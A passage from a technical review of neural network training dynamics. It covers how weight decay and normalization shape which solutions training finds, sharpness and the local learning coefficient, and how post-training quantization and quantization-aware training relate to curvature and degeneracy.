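For example, the loss L = w₂²/(w₁² + w₂²) depends only on the direction of (w₁, w₂). At (1, 1) the gradient is (−0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to the weights, and at (2, 2) it is half as large. The loss reaches its minimum of zero wherever w₂ = 0 and w₁ ≠ 0. The curvature there in the w₂ direction is 2/w₁², which is 2 at (1, 0) and 200 at (0.1, 0). These two points represent the same function, so raw sharpness is as unreliable here as Dinh and colleagues found it for ordinary networks.

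### Weight decay as a step-size setting

A step at right angles to the weights always makes them longer. With learning rate η and decay coefficient δ, Pythagoras's theorem gives

new |w|² = (1 − ηδ)²|w|² + η²|∇L|².

Without decay, the length can only grow, and each step turns the weights less. With decay, growth and shrinkage balance when

η|∇L|/|w| ≈ √(2ηδ).

The left side is the angle, in radians, by which one step rotates the weights. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) and *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) identify √(2ηδ) as the effective learning rate at this equilibrium. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.0005, the angle is √0.0001 = 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees per step. Doubling the gradients leaves this angle unchanged because the weights settle at a length √2 times greater.

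At these settings, the length takes roughly 1/(4ηδ) = 5,000 steps to approach equilibrium. If the learning rate then drops to 0.01, the angle falls at once to 0.001. It climbs back towards 0.003 as decay shortens the weights, but this takes tens of thousands of steps. The effective learning rate can therefore differ from the scheduled one for a long time.

AdamW gives the same formula when its updates are mostly noise. The weights then settle at a size of √(η/(2δ)), and dividing a step of size η by this gives √(2ηδ). For the language model settings used earlier, a learning rate of 0.0006 and decay of 0.1, the angle is 0.011 radians, close to the value for the image classifier settings above.

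For scale-invariant weights, an exponentially increasing learning rate can replace weight decay entirely, a result that *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) credits to Li and Arora. For plain gradient descent, the learning rate has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − ηδ)² per step. In the example, this is an increase of 0.01% per step, which compounds to a factor of about 22,000 over 100,000 steps. The weights grow instead of settling, but the network computes the same function at every step as it would with decay.

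Decay therefore does not limit which functions a scale-invariant network can represent. Shrinking the weights lowers the penalty without changing the function or the loss, so the penalized objective has no minimum. In the example with the product of two weights, by contrast, the penalty moved the minimum and could set the product to zero. Real networks usually also contain weights that are not scale-invariant, and decay still penalizes those.

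### Few extra flat directions

Changing the length of a scale-invariant group of weights doesn't change the loss, so each group adds one flat direction and lowers the upper limit on the local learning coefficient (LLC) by 1/2. ResNet18 has about 4,800 batch-normalized channels and 11 million weights, so its scale-invariant groups lower a limit of about 5.6 million by 2,400, or 0.04%.

LayerNorm also affects the weights that come after it. Chun (2026), in *The Geometric Cost of Normalization*, considers a single linear layer with d inputs and m outputs. Because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, the inputs always sum to zero, so adding the same number to all the weights of one output doesn't change that output. This adds one flat direction per output and lowers the layer's LLC from md/2 to m(d − 1)/2. The reduction is 1/d of the original LLC, or about 0.13% for a layer with 768 inputs. RMSNorm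 does not subtract the mean, so it leaves the LLC unchanged.

Chun tested the principle with five inputs and four outputs. The exact LLC is 10 for unrestricted inputs and 8 when they are confined to a flat surface through the origin. The sampler's estimates were 12.0 and 9.9, both about 2 too high, but the difference between them was nearly correct. This supports comparing estimates rather than relying on individual values. In the experiments with LayerNorm itself, the drop matched the prediction for small layers, but at ten outputs the median drop was 3.7 instead of the predicted 5. These experiments omitted LayerNorm's learned gain and shift. With a shift, the drop generally occurs only if the next layer has a bias.

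The proof and the experiments cover only single layers. No published LLC estimates appear to compare whole networks trained with and without normalization. Such a comparison would have to account for differences in weight length, for example by rescaling every scale-invariant group of weights to length 1 before sampling.

There are therefore too few flat directions to matter much. If normalization has a large effect on degeneracy, it must do so by changing which solutions training finds.

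### The edge of stability

Near a minimum with curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. The distance shrinks if h is below 2/η and grows if h is above it. With η = 0.02, the threshold is 100. A curvature of 90 multiplies the distance by −0.8, so the weights overshoot the minimum but still converge to it, while a curvature of 110 multiplies it by −1.2, so they overshoot and move farther away with each step.

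*Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (Lyu, Li and Arora, 2022) describes experiments by Cohen and colleagues in which gradient descent, using all the training data at each step, tended to raise the sharpness to about this threshold, 2/η, and then keep it there. The loss went up and down from step to step but still fell over longer periods. This regime is called the edge of stability. Training can continue there without diverging because the loss is not exactly quadratic, and large oscillations tend to push the weights towards less sharp regions.

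In scale-invariant networks, weight decay helps produce this regime. Close to a minimum the gradient is small, so decay shrinks the weights and the raw curvature rises as 1/|w|². In the two-weight example with η = 0.1, the curvature 2/w₁² reaches the threshold of 20 when w₁ has shrunk to about 0.32. The bounces then get larger and produce larger gradients, which make the weights grow and lower the curvature, until decay shrinks the weights again and the cycle repeats.

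### Towards lower sharpness on the sphere

Lyu and colleagues remove the effect of weight length by measuring spherical sharpness, the largest Hessian eigenvalue after rescaling the weight vector to length 1. They prove that once gradient descent with weight decay reaches the edge of stability, it moves along the set of minima towards lower spherical sharpness.

The reason can be seen in a valley with the loss ½S(y)x², where x is the position across the valley, y is the position along it, and S(y) is the curvature across it. On the valley floor, where x = 0, the gradient is zero and the weights don't move. Away from the floor, the gradient along the valley is ½S′(y)x², so each step moves y towards a smaller S. At the edge of stability, the weights keep bouncing between the two sides, so they keep drifting towards the flatter end. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps would instead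 stop at the first minimum it reached.

The drift is slow. In the theorem, each step advances it in proportion to ηδ, and spherical sharpness can fall by a factor of at most e² (about 7.4) in 1/(ηδ) steps. Pracher and colleagues found the same time scale for grokking under weak decay.

Lyu and colleagues also show that, in the simple case of linear regression with batch normalization and more weights than examples, the drift leads to the linear function that fits the data with the smallest coefficients. An ordinary L2 penalty would favor the same function, but here weight decay acts only by keeping training at the edge of stability.

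They then trained a VGG-11 image classifier on CIFAR-10, using the full dataset at each step and batch normalization after every linear layer. It classified all the training images correctly after about 680 steps. Over the next 47,000 steps, spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, and test accuracy later reached 84.3%. Without weight decay, spherical sharpness and test accuracy stopped changing once the loss was small, leaving test accuracy at 66.4%. Without normalization, test accuracy was 56.8%.

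These results are good evidence that normalization and decay together change which solution training finds, since the network without decay also fitted the data. They are weaker evidence that lower sharpness causes the improvement. Most of the accuracy gain came after training became unstable, whereas the theorem describes small oscillations near a set of minima. The theorem also requires full-batch training, a very small ηδ and a network whose weights are all scale-invariant.

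A weakness of spherical sharpness is that it fixes the total length of the weights but not how that length is divided between layers. If two layers are separately scale-invariant, shortening the weights of one and lengthening those of the other changes the spherical sharpness but not the function the network computes. Part of a fall in spherical sharpness could therefore come from layers reaching more equal lengths.

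Lower sharpness also need not mean a lower LLC. The theorem assumes that the Hessian has the same rank at every minimum in the set and that all the Hessian's flat directions run along the set. The LLC is then half that rank at every minimum, so it stays constant as sharpness falls. A flatter minimum still has a larger volume of low-loss weights around it, but this changes the constant c in the volume law, not the exponent. Outside these assumptions, the LLC could also change. In an experiment on filling in the missing entries of a 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2, the recovered matrix moved towards low rank as spherical sharpness fell, and test error dropped from 1.12 to 0.013. Lyu and colleagues leave open why lower sharpness favors low rank there.

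### When decay raises sharpness and when it lowers it

In networks without scale invariance, decay can instead reduce raw sharpness. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, trained small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent. Stronger decay slowed the rise in sharpness in every architecture they tested. In convolutional networks, sharpness still reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate, though with smaller oscillations. In a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 200 units, a learning rate of 0.02 and decay δ of 0.02, sharpness levelled off near 80, below the 2/η − δ = 99.98 that the usual argument predicts.

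Many single steps still raised the loss even as it declined overall, so training was not stable in the ordinary sense. A sharpness below 2/η therefore does not prove that training has left the edge of stability. The experiments used small networks because tracking the curvature takes a lot of computation. They do not show that the lower sharpness improved generalization.

Saether and colleagues trace the effect to how sharpness changes with the size of the weights. Decay moves the weights by −ηδw, which changes the sharpness S by about −ηδ(w · ∇S). In their fully connected network, larger weights made the loss sharper, so w · ∇S was positive and decay lowered S. With enough decay, this reduction outweighed gradient descent's tendency to raise S. In a fully scale-invariant network, S is proportional to 1/|w|², so w · ∇S = −2S and decay raises the raw sharpness.

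Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, show that weight decay can destabilize training by shrinking scale-invariant weights, even when only some of the network's weights are scale-invariant. Halving the norm of those weights quadruples the largest eigenvalue of their part of the Hessian, and the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian is at least as big. Training at a given learning rate therefore becomes unstable when the norm falls below a minimum. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, increasing the weight decay caused sudden spikes in the loss of networks with batch or layer normalization, but not in the same networks without normalization.

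Stronger weight decay also caused more loss spikes in a transformer with 187 million parameters. Li and colleagues reduced the spikes and lowered the training loss by switching decay off for the feed-forward layers. This shows that strong decay can harm optimization, but the explanation is less certain here because the feed-forward weights of a standard transformer are not scale-invariant on their own.

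### Transformers without normalization

If normalization were essential to finding good solutions, removing it should do lasting harm. Zhu and colleagues replaced every normalization layer in several transformers with Dynamic Tanh:

y = gain × tanh(αx) + shift.

α is a single learned number for each layer, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Tanh was chosen because LayerNorm in trained transformers similarly leaves most signals in proportion but compresses extreme values, the outliers that also make models hard to round to low precision. During training, α stayed close to one over the standard deviation of the incoming signals, so it partly normalized them. Training diverged when the tanh was removed.

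Dynamic Tanh does not make weights scale-invariant, because doubling its input changes its output. But doubling the weights that feed it while halving its scale parameter α leaves the output unchanged, so a flat direction remains. Replacing normalization with Dynamic Tanh therefore hardly changes the number of flat directions, although gradients no longer have to be at right angles to the weights.

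In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for better curves and chose Derf, which uses the error function, a slightly steeper S-shape. In *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, Abouzeid (2026) compared both replacements with RMSNorm in a one-billion-parameter model, using AdamW and Muon, a newer optimizer that makes each matrix update equally large in all directions. The table shows the losses of Zhu and colleagues' LLaMA models, Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 model, and Abouzeid's models.

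| Model and training | Normalized | Dynamic Tanh | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, 200 billion tokens (training loss) | 1.59 | 1.60 | not tested |
| LLaMA 70B, 200 billion tokens (training loss) | 1.45 | 1.45 | not tested |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters (held-out loss) | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| 1 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens, AdamW (held-out loss) | 3.88 | 4.20 | 4.19 |
| 1 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens, Muon (held-out loss) | 3.32 | 3.54 | 4.29 |

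The LLaMA results show that a large language model can reach the same loss without normalization. To achieve this, Zhu and colleagues tuned the starting value of α for each model size and added a learned scale after the embeddings. Abouzeid used published default values and stopped after 1,000 steps, so his gaps of about 0.3 with AdamW may partly reflect slower early progress or poor tuning.

RMSNorm keeps signals at a standard size however large the weights become, so the choice of optimizer matters less than it does with Derf. Late in training with Derf, Muon's weights in a deep layer were about 2.2 times as large as AdamW's, which pushed 83% of Derf's inputs there onto the flat ends of its curve, compared with 10% under AdamW. Starting α at 0.3 instead of 0.5 recovered about 80% of the lost performance. Depth can also cause trouble. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues,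 2026) describes Dynamic Tanh as fragile in deep networks, and *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) finds that deeper networks with Derf need a smaller α or a lower learning rate to train stably.

There is some evidence from image classifiers that the replacements also change the solution. Chen and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet, then measured the loss on the training images without the random distortions used during training. Derf had a higher loss than LayerNorm (0.268 against 0.262) but also a higher test accuracy (82.8% against 82.3%), so a better fit to the training data cannot explain its gain. They suggest that Derf overfits less because it cannot adapt to the statistics of each input. However, the two networks' training losses were not equal, and the advantage disappeared in GPT-2. The evidence also does not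 extend to batch normalization, which Dynamic Tanh struggled to replace in ResNets.

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, separate normalization's role early in training from its role in the finished network. They began training small language models with ordinary RMSNorm, then gradually replaced the internal normalization layers with fixed rescaling that could be merged into the neighbouring weights. In models with 1 to 30 million parameters, the held-out loss ended only 0.7% to 1.5% higher than with normalization throughout. The internal normalization layers therefore contributed little to the finished networks, even if they had helped early in training.

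The last normalization layer, just before the output, was harder to remove because it stops the network from reducing the loss by enlarging the final signal. Without it, the network could lower its cross-entropy loss simply by making its output scores larger, and the scores grew rapidly. Kanavalau and colleagues largely prevented this by adding a penalty that held the final signal near a fixed size. The fully normalization-free models then ended with losses 0.8% to 1.8% above the baseline. These experiments used no weight decay, so they do not test the drift towards lower sharpness that normalization and weight decay produce together.

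## Rounding a finished model: what quantization reveals about degeneracy

Developers often store a trained language model with 8, 4 or even 3 bits per weight instead of 16, because this saves memory and usually makes the model faster. Post-training quantization does this by rounding the finished model's weights to a coarse grid. The rounding moves the weights a short distance from the solution that training found, so the rise in loss measures how sensitive that solution is to small changes in its weights. Rounding during training, by contrast, can change which solution training finds.

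### The cost of a uniform grid

A uniform grid has the same spacing Δ everywhere. Rounding moves each weight to the nearest grid point, so with Δ = 0.02 a weight of 0.047 becomes 0.04. The error lies between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. If the grid is fine compared with the spread of the weights, the errors are spread about evenly over this range, with a mean of zero and a variance of Δ²/12.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small change e in the weights raises the loss by about ½eᵀHe, where H is the Hessian. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this expansion to explain why both fine-tuning and quantization damage a model. If the errors in different weights are independent, their products average to zero, and only the diagonal of H matters:

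expected increase in loss ≈ ½ × (Δ²/12) × tr H = (Δ²/24) tr H.

With b bits and weights that span a range R, the spacing is R/(2ᵇ − 1). Suppose R is 0.3 and the trace is 6,000. Rounding to four bits gives a spacing of 0.02 and raises the loss by 0.1. With eight bits, the spacing is 17 times finer, so the increase is 17² = 289 times smaller, about 0.0003.

The objection of Dinh and colleagues that rescaling can make any minimum sharp also does not apply to this formula, provided that each layer has its own grid fitted to its largest weights. Multiplying a layer's weights by α multiplies its grid spacing Δ by α and divides its contribution to tr H by α², so the product Δ² tr H stays the same. For the same reason, weight decay cannot make a scale-invariant layer easier to round just by shrinking its weights.

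For very coarse grids, the formula is only a guide because the loss is no longer quadratic. It also doesn't describe methods such as GPTQ, which uses sample text to adjust the weights so that their rounding errors partly cancel.

### How many bits a solution needs

Solving the formula for the spacing that raises the loss by ε gives the number of bits per weight:

b ≈ ½ log₂(1/ε) + ½ log₂(R² tr H/24).

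When the trace quadruples, each weight needs one more bit, so flatter solutions need fewer bits. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* attributes this idea to *Flat Minima* (1997), in which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to measure a trained network's complexity by how precisely one has to specify its weights. They expected flat solutions to generalize better because such solutions have shorter descriptions.

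In this formula, curvature changes only the constant, and the term that grows as ε shrinks is the same for every minimum. Einar Urdshals and four colleagues, who wrote *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, argue that in a degenerate network the growing term depends on the local learning coefficient (LLC), λ:

1. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's is roughly ε^λ.
2. With d weights, a grid cell with sides of length h has volume hᵈ.
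3. The coarsest acceptable grid has cells as large as the low-loss region, so hᵈ = ε^λ and h = ε^(λ/d).
4. The number of levels per weight is proportional to 1/h, so the number of bits is (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

If the loss curves upward in every direction, λ = d/2 and the result is ½ log₂(1/ε), as before. If λ is d/20, halving the tolerance requires 0.05 more bits per weight instead of 0.5.

### A cell can be small and still stick out

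The third step is the weak one because it compares volumes and ignores shape. For the loss w₁² and a tolerance of 0.0001, the low-loss region in the square from −1 to 1 is a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long. A square cell with sides of 0.2 has the same area, 0.04, but is ten times as wide as the strip. At the cell's edge, where w₁ = 0.1, the loss is 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance.

The next table compares the number of bits per weight given by the volume argument with the number needed to keep a whole square cell inside the low-loss region, ignoring constants.

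| Loss | Volume argument | Whole cell inside |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1/2 × log₂(1/ε) | 1/2 × log₂(1/ε) |
| w₁² | 1/4 × log₂(1/ε) | 1/2 × log₂(1/ε) |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/8 × log₂(1/ε) | 1/6 × log₂(1/ε) |

For w₁², the flat direction w₂ saves no bits, because the grid is as fine along the strip as across it. The rounding formula implies the same for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, however many flat directions it has. A code that used all its bits for w₁ and none for w₂ would achieve the average of 1/4.

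Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the volume condition is only a surrogate for containment and that this part of their argument is less formal. They also prove that the excess length of an ideal code, which describes first a model and then the data, grows as λ log n for n examples. However, this code gives short descriptions to functions that occupy a large volume of weights, and a uniform grid does not.

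### Rounding and the LLC in Pythia

They tested the link on models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. At each checkpoint, they clipped the largest weights at whatever threshold gave the lowest loss, rounded all the weights to evenly spaced levels, and found the smallest number of levels that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. This tolerance is loose because it allows perplexity to rise by 65%.

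The required number of levels rose linearly with the estimated LLC over a large range of checkpoints (R² of at least 0.98). The fits omit some of the plotted checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues also excluded everything after step 90,000 because the original training runs seemed unstable. Their rounding method failed at step 90,000 for two of the small models.

The paper describes a linear relationship between the LLC and bits, but its plots show levels. Bits are the logarithm of levels, so the theory predicts that levels grow exponentially with the LLC. Over a narrow range, the fits cannot distinguish linear from exponential growth. If bits rose exactly in proportion to the LLC and the checkpoints evenly covered one doubling of levels, a straight line fitted to the levels would still have an R² of 0.99, or 0.97 over two doublings.

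The size of the predicted effect is a bigger problem. The LLC estimates were in the hundreds, for models with up to billions of weights. With an LLC of 500, a billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives 0.0000005 bits per weight. A change of a few hundred in the LLC should therefore have no visible effect on the number of levels. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may be far too low. If so, the experiment tests only whether the LLC and the number of levels rise together.

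Both also rise with the training step, so almost anything else that grew steadily during training would correlate with them. And there is a reason for the estimates to follow rounding error that has little to do with degeneracy. The sampler used t = 30 and a pull of strength γ = 300. At a quadratic minimum, a direction with curvature h then adds

½ × 30h/(30h + 300)

to the estimate, if the sampler runs long enough. This is nearly ½ when h is far above 10, but only about h/20 when h is far below 10. If most directions are that shallow, the estimated LLC is close to a twentieth of the Hessian's trace, and the trace is what determines the rounding error. The exact LLC would count ½ for every one of those directions.

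The correlation still supports using LLC estimates to compare checkpoints of one model, which was one of the aims. But it is weak evidence that degeneracy, rather than curvature, determines how much rounding degrades a model's performance.

### More data or a falling learning rate

In Pythia and many other models, later checkpoints lose more from rounding than earlier ones. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, attribute this to the amount of training data. They trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, rounded them with GPTQ, and fitted the added loss as

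C × D^0.51/N^0.34 × e^(−b/0.59),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and b the number of bits. Doubling the data raises the added loss by about 42%, and doubling the model size lowers it by about 21%. Removing one bit multiplies it by 5.4, compared with the 4.6 that the rounding formula predicts for a step from 4 bits to 3. Beyond some amount of data, the added loss grows faster than the original loss falls, and more training makes the rounded model worse.

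In *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found almost the same dependence on data in more than 1,500 quantized versions of Pythia checkpoints. They extrapolated their law to predict that 4-bit rounding would add 0.2 to the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 17 trillion tokens, and that 2-bit and 3-bit rounding would do severe damage after 100 trillion tokens of training.

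Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that both studies failed to separate the effect of more data from the effect of a lower learning rate. Pythia's learning rate falls throughout training, so later checkpoints have both more training data behind them and a lower learning rate. To separate the two, they examined models whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of training and lowered it only at the end. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens, rounding error rose early, stayed fairly level for trillions of tokens, and then jumped when the learning rate fell. Error rose as the learning rate fell in every model family they examined, including models with up to 32 billion parameters and one trained on 15 trillion tokens.

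Their controlled experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a model with 160 million parameters at a constant learning rate, then lowered the rate in separate copies at different points between about 10 and 100 billion tokens. All the copies ended with similar rounding error, despite the large differences in data. They also repeated the experiments of Kumar and colleagues. Error grew with the amount of data under the original schedule, a gradual cosine decay. With a constant rate and a short final drop, error did not grow at 160 million parameters.

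At 70 million parameters, however, error still grew with data, though more slowly. Kumar and colleagues also found the trend in a 30-million-parameter model with a linearly falling learning rate. Each of their runs completed its own schedule, so the objection applies less directly to their results than to those of Ouyang and colleagues, who took checkpoints partway through a schedule. The learning rate probably explains most of the rise in error in large models, but very small models trained on a lot of data seem to become more fragile for another reason as well.

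In *When Flat Minima Fail*, Armstrong (2026) proposes a different trigger for the damage from rounding. He rounded all 154 checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model without correction, and found that the damage grew faster once the unrounded model stopped improving.

| Step | Learning rate (share of peak) | Perplexity before rounding | Increase at 4 bits | Increase at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
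| 30,000 | 91% | 35.7 | 9.1% | 0.04% |
| 77,000 | 50% | 33.4 | 12.7% | 0.11% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% |
| 143,000 | 10% | 35.3 | 517.1% | 0.79% |

The learning rate was still 45% of its peak when the acceleration began, so the trigger can't be a learning rate that has almost finished decaying. But this is one training run of one small model, and most of the damage came after step 98,000, when Pythia's training had probably begun a second pass through the data. Urdshals and colleagues also left out most of the checkpoints from this period as unstable.

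Armstrong concludes that the problem is specific to the 4-bit grid because 8-bit rounding raises perplexity so little. The rounding formula offers a simpler explanation. When the perplexities in the table are converted to loss, the 4-bit increases are about 110 to 230 times the 8-bit ones. The formula predicts a factor of nearly 290 if both grids span the same range. It predicts a smaller factor here because each 8-bit grid covered a whole row of weights, while each 4-bit grid covered only 128 of them.

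He also objects that a model whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is near zero can still round badly. This is possible, but it doesn't contradict the formula, which depends on the trace. In a model with 160 million weights, an average curvature of only 0.0001 gives a trace of 16,000.

### Different solutions with similar loss

Training lowers the loss but raises rounding error, so a fair test has to compare models with similar loss before rounding. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues made this comparison for peak learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003. At similar loss, the model trained with the higher rate degraded less under 3-bit and 4-bit rounding. The pattern also appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens.

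With the learning rate fixed, models trained with larger weight decay also had lower rounding error than others with comparable loss, though the effect was smaller than that of the learning rate. Decay therefore changed something about the solution besides how well it fitted the data. Shrinking the weights alone probably cannot explain this, because the rounding grid is fitted to the weights and shrinks with them.

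Averaging checkpoints can replace part of the usual drop in learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and averaged its five most recent checkpoints, saved 500 steps apart. The averaged model was worse than one trained with the usual drop before rounding, but matched or beat it after 3-bit rounding. In the OLMo 2 family, an average of several finished models also had less rounding error than any of them.

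Curvature offers a common explanation. In the controlled runs, the Hessian's trace stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the learning rate fell. Rounding error followed much the same pattern. Higher peak learning rates reduced both the trace and the largest eigenvalue. They also increased the distance between the original and the rounded weights, so the flatter landscape must have more than offset that larger distance. Kumar and colleagues also suspect rising sharpness, so the dispute is mainly about what causes the rise.

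These measurements are correlational, but Watts and colleagues changed sharpness directly. They used sharpness-aware minimization, which moves the weights a short way uphill on the loss surface, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training away from narrow valleys. They trained an existing one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 50 billion more tokens, either with this method or with the standard recipe. The sharpness-aware model lost 40% less benchmark performance after 4-bit rounding than the standard one. Along with the matched-loss comparisons, this is good evidence that training choices lead to solutions that tolerate rounding differently. We can infer little from it about the LLC, which need not change when curvature does.

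### Outliers stretch the grid

Many systems round a network's activations, the signals that pass between layers, as well as its weights. Some channels in transformers carry activation outliers, which are signals far larger than the rest. If most signals lie between −1 and 1 but one is 60, an 8-bit grid that reaches 60 has a spacing of about 0.47, which leaves only five values for the ordinary signals. A 4-bit grid with the same range rounds them all to zero.

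Outliers increase rounding error by widening the spacing between rounded values, not by changing the shape of the loss. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) describes methods that rotate the signals and weights together, which removes the outliers without changing the function the network computes. A suitable rotation could spread a signal of 60 in one channel across 64 channels, with 7.5 in each. Rotating the weights changes neither the LLC nor the Hessian's trace, but it can greatly reduce rounding error. A network that performs poorly after rounding is therefore not necessarily less degenerate.

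Weight decay can reduce outliers, especially if it also applies to the gains of normalization layers, which developers usually exempt. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) found that decaying these gains made outliers much smaller in a small language model and left its 16-bit performance about the same. Adding gates that can switch off an attention head's output had a similar benefit. In a model with 125 million parameters, the gates cut the largest activation from about 340 to 36. Rounding weights and activations to 8 bits raised perplexity from 15.6 to 16.4 with the gates and from 15.8 to 21.2 without them.

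*S2D* (2026) attributes outliers to the largest singular values of the weight matrices, which ordinary weight decay shrinks no faster than the others. Penalizing only those values reduced the outliers and improved accuracy when both weights and activations were quantized to 4 bits.

The optimizer matters too. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) compares GPT-2 models by the kurtosis of their activations, a measure of how extreme the largest values are. Kurtosis was about 140 with Adam and 3 with stochastic gradient descent, which is the value for a normal distribution. The model trained with stochastic gradient descent also had the highest perplexity, so poorer training could explain part of the difference. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that survived 4-bit rounding much better than one trained with Adam, but its developers had changed the normalization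 layers and the embeddings as well as the optimizer.

Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, made a cleaner comparison by training models to the same loss with six optimizers, then rounding weights and activations to 4 bits. Before rounding, the 760-million-parameter models performed about equally. Afterward, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 59.3% with Shampoo, 59.2% with AdamW, 50.0% with Muon and 46.2% with SOAP. Shampoo's model had the largest outliers and Muon's the smallest, the opposite of what one would expect if outliers determined how much accuracy is lost to rounding.

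Vlassis and colleagues explain this by following the error through the network. Outliers affect the error that each layer adds, but most of the final error comes from earlier layers and grows or shrinks as it passes through later ones. The linear layers of models trained with Muon amplified this earlier error the most. High learning rates make weights easier to round, but in the same experiments they consistently produced larger outliers.

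*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) finds that training limits this growth. When pretrained and randomly initialized models have similar errors in their weights, the error in the signals grows more slowly in the pretrained ones, because the error each layer adds tends to oppose the error from earlier layers. The rounding formula treats errors as independent, so it omits this cancellation.

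## Training with rounded weights: whether low precision selects flatter solutions

If developers round the weights during training instead of afterward, the network can adapt to the rounding, which usually preserves more accuracy at 4 bits or fewer. Training may also reach a different solution. Many researchers expect a flatter one, because rounding the weights of a flat solution increases the loss only slightly.

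### One training step

Quantization-aware training keeps a full-precision copy w of each weight, along with a rounded value ŵ on a grid with spacing Δ. Each step has four parts:

1. Divide w by Δ, clip the result to the range that the bits can represent, round it to the nearest whole number and multiply by Δ. This gives ŵ.
2. Compute the loss using ŵ.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to ŵ, and treat it as the gradient for w. If w was outside the range, use zero.
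4. Update w.

The third part is the straight-through gradient. The exact gradient would be useless, because a tiny change in w almost never changes ŵ.

Suppose the loss is (ŵ − 0.6)², where ŵ is the weight w rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. If w starts at 0.70, it rounds to 0.5, where the gradient is −0.2, so w rises by 0.02 per step to 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76. At 0.76 it rounds to 1, where the gradient is 0.8, so w drops to 0.68 and begins to climb again. The rounded weight then spends four steps out of five at 0.5 and one at 1. Its average is 0.6, which would minimize the loss, but the actual loss switches between 0.01 and 0.16, and the finished model depends on when training stops.

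### Three effects on the solution

Training with rounded weights could smooth the loss. If rounding errors were independent random noise with a mean of zero, training would minimize the average loss over a small box around w. For small errors, this average is the original loss plus Δ²/24 times the Hessian's trace. The added term penalizes curvature, and it is also the predicted increase in loss from rounding a finished model. *Stabilizing Quantization-Aware Training by Implicit-Regularization on Hessian Matrix* (Pang and Cai, 2025) derives a penalty of this kind, and *QGen* (2024) also presents quantization as a form of regularization.

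For the product of two weights, the calculation is exact. With independent errors of variance Δ²/12 in a and b, the average of (ab − c)² becomes

(ab − c)² + (Δ²/12)(a² + b²) + a constant.

Random noise here acts as weight decay with γ = Δ²/12 and favors balanced factors. This preference disappears if each factor has its own grid, scaled to its size, because rescaling the factors then doesn't change the term the noise adds to the loss.

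Rounding also restricts the weights to a grid, which need not favor flat solutions. If c = 1 and the grid contains the multiples of 0.5, then (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) are both on the grid and both fit perfectly. The second is sharper, with a Hessian trace of 8.5 compared with 4 at the first.

Finally, the straight-through gradient is biased because it is computed at ŵ but applied to w. This bias can make weights oscillate between grid points, as in the one-weight example. Pang and Cai list it among the causes of instability in quantization-aware training, along with errors that grow from layer to layer.

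### Why rounding is not random noise

The smoothing argument holds only if the error in each weight varies from step to step, but rounding gives the same error until the weight changes. In the two-weight example, the loss and gradient are both zero at (2, 0.5), so training that reaches this point stays there. Random noise of the same size as the rounding error would push the weights towards (1, 1).

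Rounding errors also may not average to zero. Xia, Pang and Deng (2025), in *Efficiently Training A Flat Neural Network Before It has been Quantizated*, estimate the mean error in each channel and find that it is not zero. Training that adds noise with that mean minimizes a shifted version of the smoothed loss. They avoid the shift by adding the difference between two successive noise samples. A nonlinear layer biases even zero-mean noise. For example, adding zero-mean noise of variance v to a signal x and squaring the result gives x² + v on average.

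Oscillation can also leave a weight where a finer grid increases the loss. In the one-weight example, the copy oscillates around 0.75, the boundary between two grid points, although the best value is 0.6. If training stops at 0.74 and the developer then halves the grid spacing, the weight rounds to 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.0225. Protsenko, Kharkevich and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Network Quantization by Learning Low-Loss Subspaces* that models from quantization-aware training often lose accuracy when the number of bits changes afterward. A solution in the middle of a wide, flat region should tolerate a finer grid.

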